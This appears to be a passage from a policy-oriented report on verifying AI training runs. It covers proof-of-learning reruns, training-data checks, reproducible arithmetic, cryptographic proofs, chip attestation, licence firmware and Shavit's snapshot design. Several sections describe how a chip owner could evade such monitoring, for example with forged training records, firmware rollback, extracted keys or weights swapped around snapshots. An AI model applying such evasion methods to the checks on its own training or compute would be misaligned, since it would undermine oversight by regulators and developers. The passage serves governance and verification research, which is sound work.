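Monitoring training also gives inspectors more time to detect a violation. A state can replace a drone's software in hours, but a large training run takes weeks, so regular checks might catch a forbidden run before it finishes. This makes Nitze's standard achievable. Hashes remain useful, but because weights change throughout training, a single hash taken after an inspection is no longer enough. Shavit's 2023 design uses a series of them.

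A few countries can also control the supply chain for chips. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together hold 90% of the market for chipmaking equipment. This weakens the contrast that Zaidi and Dafoe drew in 2021, at least for the largest models.

The advantage lasts only until training ends. Lamberth and Scharre note that developers released open equivalents of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E within about fifteen months, and that somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA online. Running these models takes relatively little compute. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on compute. The compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a total reduction by a factor of about 4,000.

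Inspectors at a data centre also can't check compliance with the rule Mittelsteadt started from, because the same trained model could advise a human operator or fire the weapon itself, depending on how someone connects it inside the drone.

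## Proof-of-learning: checking a training record by rerunning part of it

Under Mittelsteadt's proposal, an inspector examines a weapon long after any AI inside it has been trained. In March 2021, a month after his brief, seven researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a way to check the training itself. Their method, which they developed without regulators or treaties in mind, uses records that many developers already keep.

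In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues set out to help settle disputes over who owns a model. A post about the work by Jia and colleagues, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, notes that training a model such as GPT-3 may cost millions of dollars, which makes theft a serious risk. Anyone with a copy of the weights can claim to have trained the model. The same method could help a developer who pays strangers to do part of a training run on their computers check that they did the work.

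### How the check works

During training, the Prover saves the weights every k steps, where each step processes one batch. It also records the training settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples. It then encrypts this record so that only the Verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. Nobody can then copy the record and claim to have had it first.

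If a dispute arises, the Verifier decrypts the record and looks at the starting weights. When the Prover claims to have started from random numbers, a statistical test can check whether the weights follow the expected pattern. In the paper's experiments, the test detected training after seven steps on average in one model and after a single step in another, when both were still barely better than guessing. According to Jia and colleagues, most developers instead start from an existing model, in which case the Prover must also supply a record for that model.

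The Verifier then goes through the record one epoch at a time, an epoch being one pass through the training data. It measures how far the weights moved between saves and picks the Q segments with the largest movement. For each one, it loads the saved weights W(i), feeds in the same batches with the same settings for k steps, and obtains its own result, W′(i+k). The segment passes if

‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

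The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights, often computed by squaring the difference for each weight, adding the squares and taking the square root. The tolerance ε is fixed before the check begins.

The Verifier reruns the largest weight changes because honest training moves the weights in small steps, while a record assembled from unrelated pieces must contain a jump somewhere. When the researchers joined the records of two separate runs, the jump was much larger than any honest step. Rerunning the largest step in each epoch would have been enough to find it. With the same number of steps chosen at random, the chance of finding it would have been 1 in 390.

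### Why reruns don't match

The tolerance is necessary because two runs of the same training program, with the same data and starting weights, normally end with different weights. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then rounds 1.008 to 1.01.

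AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel circuits, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary, which slightly changes the result. Each training step then builds on the result of the one before. Jia and colleagues show mathematically that the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. The Verifier therefore reruns short segments, each starting from weights that the Prover saved.

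### The experiments

The researchers trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images. Each model made 200 passes, or epochs, through its dataset at 390 steps per epoch, for a total of 78,000 steps.

The researchers measured errors on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models of the same design. When they reran the whole training of ResNet-20 from the same starting weights, the result was 0.955 away from the original, almost as far as an independently trained one. When they reran a single step, the error was about 0.001. A setting that makes the software behave more predictably reduced the error for the whole run to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. It didn't help ResNet-50.

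The cost of checking depends on how often the Prover saves. Suppose it saves every 10 steps, so that an epoch of 390 steps has 39 segments, and the Verifier reruns two of them per epoch. The share of the training that the Verifier repeats is

Q × k / S = 2 × 10 / 390 ≈ 5%

where S is the number of steps in an epoch. Over 200 epochs this makes 4,000 steps out of 78,000. In return, the Prover has to store 7,800 copies of the weights, although storing them as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones halves the space.

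Many developers already save the weights once an epoch. Jia and colleagues stress that this is frequent enough to keep the error well below the distance between unrelated models, so the Prover needs no extra storage. But each epoch is then a single segment, so a Verifier who reruns one segment per epoch repeats the entire training. The Prover has to save the weights more often, and so use more storage, if the Verifier is to rerun only part of the training.

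The Verifier also has to see the data in every segment it reruns. In the example above, it would see about 5% of the pictures in each epoch, and because the batches change between epochs, it would see nearly all of them over 200 epochs. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only about once, so rerunning 5% of the training would expose about 5% of the text.

### What a passed check is worth

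The scheme's security rested partly on a conjecture by Jia and colleagues that working backwards from the finished weights to a believable record would always take at least as much computation as training. Small experiments supported this, but the researchers couldn't prove it. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), later papers showed that a dishonest Prover could pass the original check with false records that took little computation to produce.

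Passing a rerun no longer showed that the Prover had done the work, though failing one still counted against the Prover. A court could not award a model based on the record alone, and a developer could not safely rely on it when paying strangers for training. In 2024 the same survey still listed making the method robust and scalable as unsolved problems.

Even if the original check had held, regulators would have had another problem. It was designed to stop people from forging a record for less than the cost of training. Its definitions count anyone who repeats the entire training as honest, which makes sense in a dispute over ownership. But a large developer trying to hide a forbidden dataset has already paid for its training run and may be willing to spend much more on a false record.

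### Checking which data trained a model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) take up this harder case in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They ask how an outsider can confirm which data produced a model. An auditor who knows that a model was trained on texts about writing cyberattacks knows which abilities to test. The auditor can also estimate the compute from the amount of data, so a developer might underreport the data to stay below a compute threshold. The paper's goal is less strict than the "proof-of-training-transcript" in Shavit's own design, which also covers the training settings.

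The Prover gives the Verifier the training transcript, including the data, the code and the saved weights. A government that repeated every run in full would need as much compute as all developers combined. Choi and colleagues therefore use low-compute tests on every segment and rerun only those that look suspicious, plus a few that the Verifier picks at random.

As one safeguard, the Prover hashes the whole dataset before training and uses the result to generate both the starting weights and the order in which the model will read the data. Changing even one document afterward would change that order, and the saved weights would no longer match it. This makes it very hard to find a more innocent-looking dataset that could have produced the same model.

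Another test relies on memorisation. A model does slightly better on text that it has just read than on text it has never seen, and the effect fades as training continues. For a piece of text d and a set of saved weights W, the researchers define

M(d, W) = average error on unseen text − error on d

If the transcript is accurate, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. The Verifier can look for the jump by sampling 1% of the text in each segment. This only requires running the model, which takes about a third as much compute per example as training. The full test uses four such samples, so it adds 4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% to the compute of the original run, not counting reruns.

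The researchers tried the tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved at 18 points during training. They also examined three published models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to a billion weights, whose developers had released the exact order of the training data.

The memorisation jump appeared in all of these models and became clearer as they grew. When the researchers skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared text in a segment, the test could tell the result from honest training. It missed undeclared text added to a segment, since the Verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. But the additions changed the weights by an unusually large amount, and rerunning the segment confirmed the difference. This worked even when the added text was only 5% of the segment and came from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The researchers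 report that their tests also caught every practical attack then published against proof-of-learning.

The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations by the formula 6 × P × D, nearly 50,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Choi and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, called their tests an opening proposal and did not prove them secure.

They also list cases that the tests miss. Small amounts of undeclared data in a few segments can go unnoticed, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or "backdoors", hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the order of the data can't be fixed before the data exists. This limitation has become more important since 2023, as developers now rely much more on training after the long first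 phase.

The Verifier also needs hardware similar to the Prover's and permission to see the Prover's secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest using a computing cluster that both parties trust and that has no outside connections. The Verifier can examine only the transcripts it receives, so in Dahlman's terms, the tests help to show that a declaration is correct but can't show that it is complete.

### Making reruns match exactly

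If reruns matched to the last digit, the Verifier could compare hashes without a tolerance, and any mismatch would be evidence against the training record. In 2021 Jia and colleagues considered storing hashes in place of weights, but because reruns are inexact, the hashes would never match.

Researchers have since found ways to get exact matches. *Verde* (2025) presents RepOps, a software library that makes different chips carry out their additions in the same order. Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, used it to train a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues describe the model as the first fully auditable open-source language model. The run used 48 H100 chips, but anyone can replay a step of it on a single consumer graphics card, which does the work of each chip in turn and should produce exactly the published hash.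 Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and the team confirmed each restart by comparing the hashes of repeated steps.

Exact reproducibility made the training about five times slower than it would have been with well-optimised ordinary software, not counting the time needed to hash the model's state after every step. At the speeds the team measured, ordinary software would have finished on the same chips in about four days, but the run took nearly 28 days of active training. Partly for this reason, OPEN-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scored lower on average in standard tests. RepOps is also proprietary, which is a drawback for a tool meant to replace trust.

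The team published the weights every 100 steps, which divides the run into about 810 segments. Suppose that a developer had falsified 10% of the segments in a run like this. A Verifier who reran 28 segments at random, or 3.5% of the training, would come across at least one false segment with probability

1 − 0.9^28 ≈ 95%

If only one segment were false, the probability would fall to 28/810, or about 3.5%. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps so that together they cover the whole run. This is possible because everything about OPEN-1B is public, whereas a company that keeps its weights and data secret could not invite volunteers.

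*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) requires no changes to the developer's software. The team ran tests to work out how NVIDIA's chips round numbers, treat values close to zero and order their additions, then wrote a program that imitates this behaviour on an ordinary processor. For three generations of NVIDIA chips, the program reproduced matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in training, without any error. The method would not slow down training, but a Verifier would still need to reproduce the remaining operations and the traffic between chips.

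The speed penalty may also shrink. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a method for training with 4-bit numbers that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and on different numbers of chips. It is often faster than ordinary training with 16-bit numbers. The comparison favors the 4-bit method, since shorter numbers are quicker to process, but it suggests that making reruns exact need not slow training fivefold.

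### Cryptographic proofs

Reruns always require someone to see the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by using cryptography to let a Prover convince a Verifier that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. The Prover would first publish cryptographic commitments, which fix the dataset and the weights without disclosing them, and then prove that the declared training program produced those weights from that dataset. The Verifier would not have to repeat any of the training.

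The difficulty is that making the proof takes so much computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, says that training is much harder to prove than running a finished model, because it takes far longer, often involves randomness, and makes each step depend on the one before. Early systems could handle only very simple models. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. A graphics processor normally completes such a step in well under a second, so the proof takes more than a thousand times as long as the training. At 15 minutes a step, proving the 78,000 steps of the 2021 ResNet experiments would take more than two years.

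Proofs take less computation when the training changes only a few weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to LoRA, a technique that adapts a finished language model by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Its smallest version takes about 17 seconds to prove a step, or roughly 47 hours for 10,000 steps. A laptop can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. This could help a Verifier learn how somebody modified a model, but it doesn't show how the original model was made.

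VGG-11 is tiny compared with a modern language model, and Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques. For such models, they instead have the Prover commit to its finished weights. The auditor then chooses some test questions, and the Prover proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Although the system's name includes "proof of training", this proof covers only the model's answers and not how it was trained. A developer could therefore obtain the certificate for a model trained on prohibited data, or with more compute than a treaty allows, provided that the finished weights do well on the auditor's questions.

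## Security features already built into chips

Reruns and cryptographic proofs both start from records that the developer hands over. A chip could instead produce evidence during training, in a form that its owner can't fake. By 2023, chipmakers were already selling most of the necessary parts for other purposes. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives several examples, including Apple's checks on iPhone apps. Google uses similar features to check remotely that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised, and many online games rely on a security device in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

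The security features in iPhones and games come closest to what a regulator would need, since both restrict the device's owner. But defeating the security on AI chips could have more serious consequences than cheating in a game, because it could let a state conceal an entire training run.

### Identity, start-up and old firmware

NVIDIA publishes few details of how its security features work. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design of the H100's security system by intercepting the exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents.

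Each H100 leaves the factory with its own secret key, stored in fuses that nobody can change afterwards. Only a small security processor inside the chip can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip.

When the chip starts, it first runs a short program stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. This program checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware checks the piece after it, and so on through the small processors that control the rest of the chip. If an owner has edited any piece, the start-up stops there. Some boards also carry a separate security controller that checks the earliest piece of firmware.

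Signatures don't prevent an owner from going back to old firmware. If version 7 has a security hole that version 8 repairs, both versions still have valid signatures, so an owner could reinstall version 7 and exploit the hole. To prevent this, the chip keeps a counter of the lowest version it will run, and the counter can only go up. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, quotes NVIDIA's product brief for the H100, which lists both signature checks and this "rollback protection". Petrie points out that the counter has to advance on each chip, so an owner who never installs version 8 can keep exploiting version 7 indefinitely.

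In 2021, NVIDIA introduced a limit that slowed some of its gaming cards when they were used to mine cryptocurrency. The limit did not last, because miners found ways around it. Petrie thinks a simple on-off control for AI chips would probably be easier to build than the mining limit, which had to distinguish mining from other work. A rule against one kind of training would be difficult for the same reason, because the firmware would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted training.

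### One attestation, from the chip to a distant checker

To see how remote attestation works in practice, suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a program on a rented H100 in another company's data centre. The hospital first wants proof that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. As Gu and colleagues reconstruct it, the check on an H100 runs as follows:

1. At start-up, the chip computes hashes of its firmware and combines them with its fused secret to derive a new pair of keys, the attestation keys. Different firmware would produce a different pair. The chip then uses its permanent identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key.
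2. A checking program, which runs in a protected part of the server's ordinary processor, collects five certificates. They form a chain from the chip's attestation key up to NVIDIA's own root certificate. The program replaces the root certificate with a copy that it already holds, in case somebody has tampered with the one it received. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates.
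3. The program requests an attestation report from the chip. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The chip signs the report with its secret attestation key, and the program checks the signature.
4. The program downloads NVIDIA's list of approved hashes for that version of the firmware and driver, checks that NVIDIA signed the list, and compares it with the report. A single mismatch is enough to fail the chip.

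The hospital is somewhere else, so it needs a result that it can check for itself. According to Intel, a remote NVIDIA service can make the comparison and return the result in a signed token. The hospital also needs a similar statement about the server's ordinary processor, which runs part of the program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer set-up in which the graphics processor releases the keys for its encrypted traffic only after the attestation has succeeded.

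The chip's report wouldn't be enough for a regulator because it doesn't show what the chip calculated after start-up. But Microsoft explains that the hardware can also sign measurements of the code inside an enclave. A verifier could therefore approve a program that records the training run, then use attestation to check that the developer ran exactly that program. CNAS expects that a developer could use such a program to prove how much compute or which dataset a run used, without handing over the data.

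NVIDIA is involved in almost every step. It issues the certificates, publishes the approved hashes and decides which certificates to withdraw. The hospital may be content with this, but a government checking whether the United States is keeping to a treaty would be relying on an American company to tell the truth.

### What the H100 offered in 2023

NVIDIA had added security features over several generations of chips, including encrypted firmware and protection against fault injection, an attack that disturbs the hardware to make it skip a check. The H100 was the company's first graphics processor with an enclave, which NVIDIA calls confidential computing mode. Brundage and colleagues had asked for this kind of feature in 2020.

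However, NVIDIA was still testing it when most of the 2023 proposals appeared. Early access began on 25 July 2023 and general release followed on 23 February 2024, according to the version history in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

In this mode, the chip reserves a protected region of its memory and encrypts its exchanges with the protected part of the CPU. It also stops the server's administrators from reading most of its internal settings. Gu and colleagues tested this restriction by reading all 4,194,304 addresses through which an administrator can normally reach the chip. With the mode switched on, 99.78% of the addresses returned zero, but 1,042 returned some other value, and NVIDIA has not documented what those addresses do.

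Gu and colleagues also found that the chip's software encrypts the content of commands but leaves some of the accompanying information readable. An attacker who controls the server could use this to reorder, repeat or drop some commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

The H100's confidential computing mode worked on only one chip at a time, which limited its use for monitoring large training runs. NVIDIA announced the general release for single graphics processors. Gu and colleagues used a server with eight H100s but could assign only one to a protected program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a later version, for the generation after the H100, that also encrypts the links between several chips in one system. A run on thousands of chips sends traffic between many such systems, and a Verifier would need evidence about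 every one.

An owner can also leave the mode off, and the chip then runs normally. A missing attestation is therefore not a sign of wrongdoing unless a rule requires one.

### When the owner is the attacker

Chipmakers designed these enclaves to protect customers who rent a computer against the company that owns it. Gu and colleagues assume a fairly determined attacker, who may control the server's software, interfere with the traffic between its processors, install different firmware or pull the chip out of its slot. They exclude attackers who open the chip's packaging to probe the connections inside. A cloud company has little reason to go that far, because it would risk ruining expensive chips and would lose its customers if they found out.

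When these features are used for governance, the party that might cheat owns the chips and can work on one in a laboratory for months. CNAS warns that commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access, and *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) makes the same point about enclaves in general. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could forge attestations from its processor. This affects AI chips too, because NVIDIA's enclave works only together with one in the server's CPU, and Gu and colleagues note that breaking the CPU's enclave undermines both.

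Petrie argues that a defence should first stop cheap attacks that an owner can repeat on thousands of chips. An attack that takes delicate work on each chip is a smaller threat to a limit on large training runs. If a technician needed a full day to alter one chip, to take a hypothetical figure, altering a cluster of 1,000 would take one person about four years. An imperfect lock could therefore still be useful when a forbidden run needs many chips.

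An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could cheat more easily by using that key to sign reports for any number of machines. A Verifier who only checked that the key was genuine wouldn't notice. To catch this, the Verifier would need a list of every chip and its location, and would have to treat two machines with the same identity as a warning sign.

Inspections could also make up for some weakness in the hardware. CNAS recommends making chips "tamper-evident" as an intermediate step, so that any attempt to open one leaves a permanent mark that an inspector can find. Making a chip tamper-proof would be much harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers tamper evidence the right standard for AI chips because it resembles what the International Atomic Energy Agency achieves in its inspections of nuclear sites. But a mark deters only owners who want to look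 compliant, so it won't stop a state that openly breaks the agreement and bars inspectors.

### Operating licences

In 2024 CNAS and the research institute RAND published studies of how governments could use these features. Both covered offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new digital licence. It is called offline because the owner can load the licence onto a chip that has no internet connection.

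CNAS proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date and any required licence was valid. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build this, mostly because of the tamper protection. Governments would also have to track who owned the chips and send inspectors where necessary.

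The US government could encourage companies to provide specific security features by promising them access to export markets. CNAS (2024) returned to the idea in December and recommended public research funding and looser export rules for chips with those features.

RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) examined how a chip could measure its own use. According to Ansari, the RAND researchers noted that the H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, the data it moves and the power it draws. Licence firmware could set limits on these counts. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but also the weakest against a determined cheat, because engineers built the counters to find faults and firmware can access them.

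Petrie's paper works out the simplest version in detail. A regulator signs a small file containing the identity number of one chip, a licence number and an allowance, counted in ticks of the chip's clock. His example allows 10^15 ticks. At 1.5 billion ticks per second, a plausible speed for a data-centre chip, this lasts

10^15 / (1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 670,000 seconds,

or nearly eight days. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the file carries its own identity number, and records the licence as used. It then counts down as it works, and at zero it stops and looks for another licence.

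Owners might try to use the same licence twice, so the chip needs a record of used licences that they can't erase. Petrie suggests using spare fuses for this, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse and lasted eight days, a hundred fuses would last about two years. Longer licences would solve this, but a regulator who wanted to stop a dangerous project would have to wait longer for the current licence to run out. Owners could also delay a shutdown by saving up licences, so Petrie would have them prove by attestation that they had used their old ones before they received more.

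Petrie estimated in 2024 that a company could develop this design in about six months and install it on chips it had already sold, through a firmware update. He says the estimate is rough because the details of the chips aren't public. The design can deny computing power to a smuggler or an unlicensed developer, but it doesn't show a regulator what a licensed developer is training.

A firmware lock also gives attackers a single point to target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading the lock over thousands of small security blocks in future chips, with each block checking for a valid licence. According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

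### Chips that enforce an agreement

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a chip that can enforce rules devised after it is made, because an on-off switch would be too crude for many of the agreements that states might want.

One proposed design puts the AI chip, its memory and a second, secure processor in a sealed enclosure. All data and instructions going in or out pass through the secure processor, which can block or encrypt them. If anyone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing many tiny fuses.

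The rules are in the secure processor's firmware. They could cap the total operations in a training run or require a safety test during training. They could also keep the weights encrypted so that the model runs only on other chips of this kind, which is close to the guarantee that Brundage and colleagues found most promising in 2020.

*flex HEGs memo* (2024), a short paper on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, sets two conditions for such a device. It must be impossible to bypass the check without destroying the chip, even by sophisticated physical tampering, and the parties must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

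Because updates can change a chip's rules, whoever controls the updates controls the chips. Petrie and colleagues proposed that each chip accept only updates signed by a minimum number of agreed parties, such as three of the five states in a treaty. Chips could be required to install an update about every three months, but an owner who objected to new rules could always return to a basic set, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. No owner could then be forced to accept anything stricter than the basic rules, but a state could also use this option to avoid a new limit.

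In their ARIA-commissioned report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the device to offer the biggest advantages in international agreements. It is meant to fill the role of a neutral third party, because none exists that every state trusts.

Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version could work, but unsure whether it could be secure enough without making the chips much worse value. Ansari raised the same concern. The secure processor handles everything that enters or leaves the chip, so it could slow training down, and nobody had published an estimate of the slowdown. An attacker would also need to defeat only one enclosure per chip.

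Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the secure processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra. Both are open-source designs for a root of trust, the small circuit that runs the first checks at start-up and on which all later checks depend. Neither can determine whether a training run is allowed, but engineers from rival states could examine either design line by line.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It covers licences, training records and ways to check a chip's location, and notes that some of these may need only software updates that use secure boot and enclaves.

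O'Gara and colleagues' most useful addition concerns the links between chips. A report from one chip doesn't show how many others worked on the same run. If chips encrypted their traffic to each other, a Verifier could confirm which ones were connected, and a rule could limit how many may connect. O'Gara and colleagues list tamper resistance and chip owners' privacy among the unsolved problems. They argue for starting the research early because a new feature takes years to reach the market.

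The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published an essay proposing a three-year programme with about $30 million in funding to build a working prototype. The essay, written by one of the people behind the flexible-guarantee reports, compares the technology to the odometer in a used car, which made buyers more willing to trust sellers by letting sellers prove how far a car had travelled.

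In April 2026, Ansari still considered on-chip measurement of compute a matter for research. CNAS estimates that development would take up to four years. Adding another four years until enough chips have the feature brings the total to between five and a half and eight years. By then, Ansari warns, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in a few countries that could require the feature in every advanced chip.

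### The backdoor objection

In August 2025 NVIDIA attacked the idea of built-in controls in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Chinese regulators had summoned the company the week before over suspicions that its H20 chips could track their users, while US policymakers were considering whether to require hardware tracking.

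Reber argued that any built-in way to disable a chip is a weakness that attackers will eventually find, and called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA's chips run in hospital scanners and air-traffic systems, so an attack could do widespread damage. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 that let officials read the encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users didn't trust it. Reber rejected the comparison with features that erase a stolen phone, because the phone's owner controls those. He said a kill switch is like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

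The objection is strongest against a hidden switch that someone can operate remotely, and none of the plans described here includes one. CNAS wrote in 2024 that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor back doors. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the secure processor sends nothing out without the owner's permission and could work with no outside connection. Its source code would be public, so the owner could build the firmware and compare it with the official version. The IFP essay also relies on openness, on the grounds that outside experts are likely to find a weakness in a design they can study.

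The Clipper Chip is also an imperfect parallel, because it was designed to let the government read private messages. An attestation report reveals hashes of the software, and a licence reveals that somebody is using a chip. A flaw in either mechanism wouldn't by itself expose what the owner computes.

These replies answer the objection about secrecy better than the objection about control. A regulator can shut down a licensed chip by not renewing its licence, and knowing this in advance does little for the owner, so the parking-brake comparison is fair. The worry about a single point of failure is also fair. A thief with the regulator's signing key could license every smuggled chip, and a fault in the licensing system could halt chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, which would help against theft but would let more people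 delay a legitimate renewal.

NVIDIA already holds the key that signs its firmware, and Petrie warns that anyone who stole it, or persuaded an employee to misuse it, could pass off altered firmware as genuine. A licensing system would add another key that could be stolen or misused.

O'Gara and colleagues see possible benefits for chipmakers. A government that could reliably monitor chips might allow exports that it would otherwise ban, and a company could enforce its terms of sale, for instance against customers who link gaming cards to train AI. They add that governments might need extremely high confidence in the monitoring before relaxing existing controls.

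Publishing the design wouldn't fully reassure a foreign buyer, who can read the source code but can't see whether the factory built the same circuit. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the available techniques for confirming that nobody had altered a chip between design and production, and concluded that none is sufficient on its own.

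## Yonadav Shavit's 2023 design for monitoring large training runs

Remote attestation lets a chip prove which firmware it is running, but this helps a regulator little unless the firmware records something about the training. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, published a design that specifies what the firmware should record and how inspectors could use the records. The paper's title, "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?", refers to a language model that DeepMind published in 2022. Training Chinchilla took 5.76 × 10^23 operations, nearly twice as many as training GPT-3.

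The design could enforce many kinds of rules, such as a cap on total compute, a ban on training data about exploiting security holes, or a limit on the share of training that uses reinforcement learning. A rule might also combine conditions, for example by requiring a model that has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code to stay below an agreed score on agreed tests. Governments could require developers to report large runs, get approval for them, or make a finished model safer before using it. Shavit thinks companies might then prefer the safer model, because they would already have paid for the safety work and would know their rivals had to pay as well.

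Shavit proposes measures on the chip, at the data centre and in the supply chain. Firmware on each chip saves a trace of the training at random moments. The developer keeps a record that has to account for every trace. Governments maintain a directory of who owns each chip, so that inspectors know which chips to examine.

### Snapshots on the chip

Each chip in a large run holds a part of the model's weights, called a shard, which contains millions or billions of numbers and changes after every training step. Shavit proposes that the firmware occasionally pause the chip briefly, copy its shard to the server's storage and compute a hash of it. The chip then keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash, sends it to a server the Verifier trusts, and can't resume work until the server confirms receipt.

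The chip's owner keeps the full copy. An inspector who later finds the hash can ask for the copy, and the owner can't substitute another because only the original shard produces that hash. The snapshots have to come at random times, because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot and put the real ones back afterwards.

The firmware also has to find the weights, since different training programs store them in different regions of the chip's memory. The chip could record which region supposedly held the weights, along with a copy of the program it was running, and the Verifier could check the claim later. A stricter option would let chips run only programs that a Verifier's server had examined and signed in advance.

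In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the snapshots would take up at most 8 gigabytes of storage a day per chip, which is cheap. Delays could be a bigger burden, since the chips in a training run work in step and the rest may have to wait when one freezes to save a snapshot. Shavit warns of these delays but doesn't estimate them.

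At this rate, a run on 222 chips would pause about 22 times a day, which hardly matters. But OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A run on 100,000 chips would pause 10,000 times a day, or about once every nine seconds. If each pause held up the whole run for one second (a hypothetical figure), the run would lose about 12% of its time. Taking one snapshot per chip every hundred days would cut the loss to about 1%, but most chips would then have no snapshot from any given month, and inspectors would have to examine nearly four times as many chips.

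The design must also prevent the owner from switching off the logging. Shavit relies on the chip to reject unsigned firmware and on the chipmaker to sign only versions that save snapshots. An owner could still run an old version for months and update it the night before an inspection, so the chip would have to attest at an earlier date that it had been updated. These measures fail if the chipmaker colludes with the owner and hides a way to disable the logging, which is a serious worry when one powerful state is checking another.

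*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away. The report also suggests trying it on existing chips, although it would add the most security on chips with strong protection.

### What the training transcript has to prove

A single shard is useless because the Verifier doesn't know the rest of the weights or even how many other shards there are. But it is very specific. Even if each weight in a shard of a million could take only two values, there would be 2^1,000,000 possible shards, and training with particular data and settings leads almost exactly to one of them. The Verifier can therefore ask the Prover to show what training led to it.

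A genuine training transcript gives the Verifier everything it needs to check whether the rules were followed. The hard part is recognising a false one. Shavit calls a method for doing this "proof-of-training-transcript" and models it on Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning.

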